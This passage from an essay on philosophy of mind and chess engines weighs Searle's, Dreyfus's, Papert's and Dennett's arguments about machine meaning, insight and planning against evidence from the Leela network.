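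McCarthy also challenged Searle's claim that the symbols could stand for anything. Searle had said that a person shuffling Chinese symbols could decide that they were chess moves, while an onlooker could take them for stock-market predictions. McCarthy compared this with breaking a code. If someone decides that the character for "dog" means IBM, it has to mean IBM every time it appears, and soon the rest of the text stops making sense. If an English message is coded by replacing each letter with another, it generally has only one solution once it is longer than about 20 letters. McCarthy thought it similarly unlikely that two very different sets of beliefs and goals would both explain a large and varied body of behaviour.

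Chess is a partial exception because its rules are symmetrical. Once neither side can castle, the rules treat left and right alike. Anyone could then read all of a program's data in mirror image, so that a knight heading from f3 to d5 is heading from c3 to e5. Only the program's connection to a real board or screen settles which reading is correct. To that extent Searle is right that the symbols alone don't fix their meaning. But in both readings the knight is heading for a square where no pawn can drive it away, so any plan the program has is the same in both.

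Searle saw no difference between symbols and neural networks, because an ordinary computer can carry out any computation that a network can. He was right about the computation, and Leela runs on ordinary computers. But networks do change the part of his argument about where meanings come from. Deep Blue's programmers decided which symbols stood for a rook. Leela's programmers decided how to encode the board and the moves, but nobody decided that the activations for h4 should carry information about a later rook move. Researchers discovered this through experiments that could have proved them wrong.

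Searle could answer that the researchers are new observers giving a meaning to electrical events, and that these events can affect a choice without meaning anything to the one who chooses. Nobody has found an experiment that would settle this, and the debate stalled long ago. Dennett complained in a letter to The New York Review of Books that he had rejected all three premises of Searle's argument in 1987, and that Searle had merely declared his points irrelevant. If Searle is right, an engine's plans mean nothing to the engine, but it would still represent the same moves, keep an aim for just as long, and respond the same way when a route is blocked.

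### Dreyfus on seeing what matters

In the 1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised an objection based on how people play. He cited a chess player who, while thinking aloud, first noticed that an opposing rook was undefended and only then worked through the moves that might win it. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". He accepted that computers could count out moves, but thought that people zeroed in through a vague awareness of the whole board, and that no digital computer could have this awareness.

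Dreyfus thought it made little sense to suppose that the player had unconsciously counted out thousands of possibilities before noticing the rook. If unconscious counting were that fast and accurate, he argued, it should continue until the best move came to mind. If it weren't good enough to do that, he saw no reason why slow, conscious counting would do better.

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, angrily accused Dreyfus of taking his own failure to imagine an algorithm as proof that there was none. Dreyfus had argued, for example, that a program could not define "danger", because whether one piece is in danger depends on whether others are. Papert answered that mutual dependence is no obstacle in itself. In the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, each unknown depends on the other, but we can still work out that x is 100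 and y is 1. A program can easily find an undefended rook by looking at every piece in turn.

Papert also rejected the appeal to experience. He argued that what thinking feels like tells us little about how the brain does it, just as a clear blue sky looks continuous even though the retina is made of separate cells. He reported with some pleasure that Dreyfus, who had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, had since lost to Greenblatt's program.

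Papert was right about the logic, but finding an undefended rook is the easy part of Dreyfus's problem. The harder part is telling which of a position's many features deserve attention, and the programs of the time were bad at it. Alpha-beta engines became strong largely by counting out enormous numbers of moves. Because they could win without zeroing in on the important features, their success did not settle whether a machine could do so.

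Leela's policy network comes much closer to what Dreyfus described. It takes in the whole board at once and gives a few moves most of the probability before the search examines any of them. The search then counts out the consequences. Dreyfus was therefore right to separate the two activities, but he was wrong that a digital computer could manage only one of them. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus described the title's two opposed visions of what computers could be. Sharkey even criticises Hubert Dreyfus for being too receptive to neural-network AI.

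The experiments on Leela also make the contrast between zeroing in and search less clear. In the knight sacrifice on g6, the network's choice depends partly on a rook move two plies later, even though a single pass through the network looks like pure zeroing in because no search program is running. Some judgements that seem to be made at a glance involve representing a line of play, and the same may be true of people.

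Zeroing in also gives a person a direction for later moves, which the policy network hasn't been shown to provide. A player who feels that Black "looks weak over here" can keep playing in that part of the board for ten moves without having decided on any of them in advance. The network may give a pawn advance on the g-file a high probability, but that probability doesn't indicate that the advance is part of an attack on the king.

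Dennett argues that contrasting Kasparov's "insight" with brute force explains nothing, because the word means only that Kasparov doesn't know how the good moves come to him. He describes Kasparov's brain as a search engine that is excellent at ignoring unpromising branches, and concludes that there is no evidence yet that its methods are very unlike Deep Blue's. The blogger's objection that this begs the question has some merit, since we can know that two methods differ without fully understanding either. Dennett himself accepts that the two search trees probably had very different shapes, and Deep Blue examined vastly more positions than any human master does.

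### Planning, consciousness and wanting

Many objections to machine planning are really about desire, emotion or consciousness. Time's *How Hard Is Chess*, an essay on Deep Blue and Kasparov, says it is absurd to think that a machine that wants and fears nothing could have a mind: "It can win at chess, but not because it wants to." Searle, too, lists Kasparov's planning together with his conscious view of the board and his thoughts about victory and defeat. A person has all of these at once, so it is natural to assume that none can exist without the others.

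Dennett separated the question of whether a machine is an intentional system from the question of whether it is conscious. He wrote in 1971 that the first is much easier to decide, and he called the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial" because it does nothing but play chess. Papert warned that discussions of whether a machine can do something keep turning into discussions of whether it would have an inner life like ours.

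None of the five tests for a goal-directed plan requires consciousness. The findings about the Sokoban agent's stored routes would be the same whether or not the agent felt anything. Anyone who reserves "plan" for conscious beings would need another word for what the agent has, and researchers would still have to find out whether chess engines have it too.

"Wanting" is more ambiguous. A planner needs some way of ranking outcomes to choose between routes, and an engine's scores provide one. It doesn't also need to be pleased by winning. A player can also care a great deal without planning, as when someone desperate to win only answers each threat as it comes.

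Caring does affect what people make plans about. Dennett observes that offering or accepting a draw, or resigning, is the one decision that connects a game of chess with the rest of life. A tired player may exchange pieces from move 15 on to reach a draw and save energy for the next morning's game, so the exchanges serve a plan for the whole tournament. An engine can imitate the result if a programmer tells it when to accept a draw, but the reason for wanting the draw is the programmer's.
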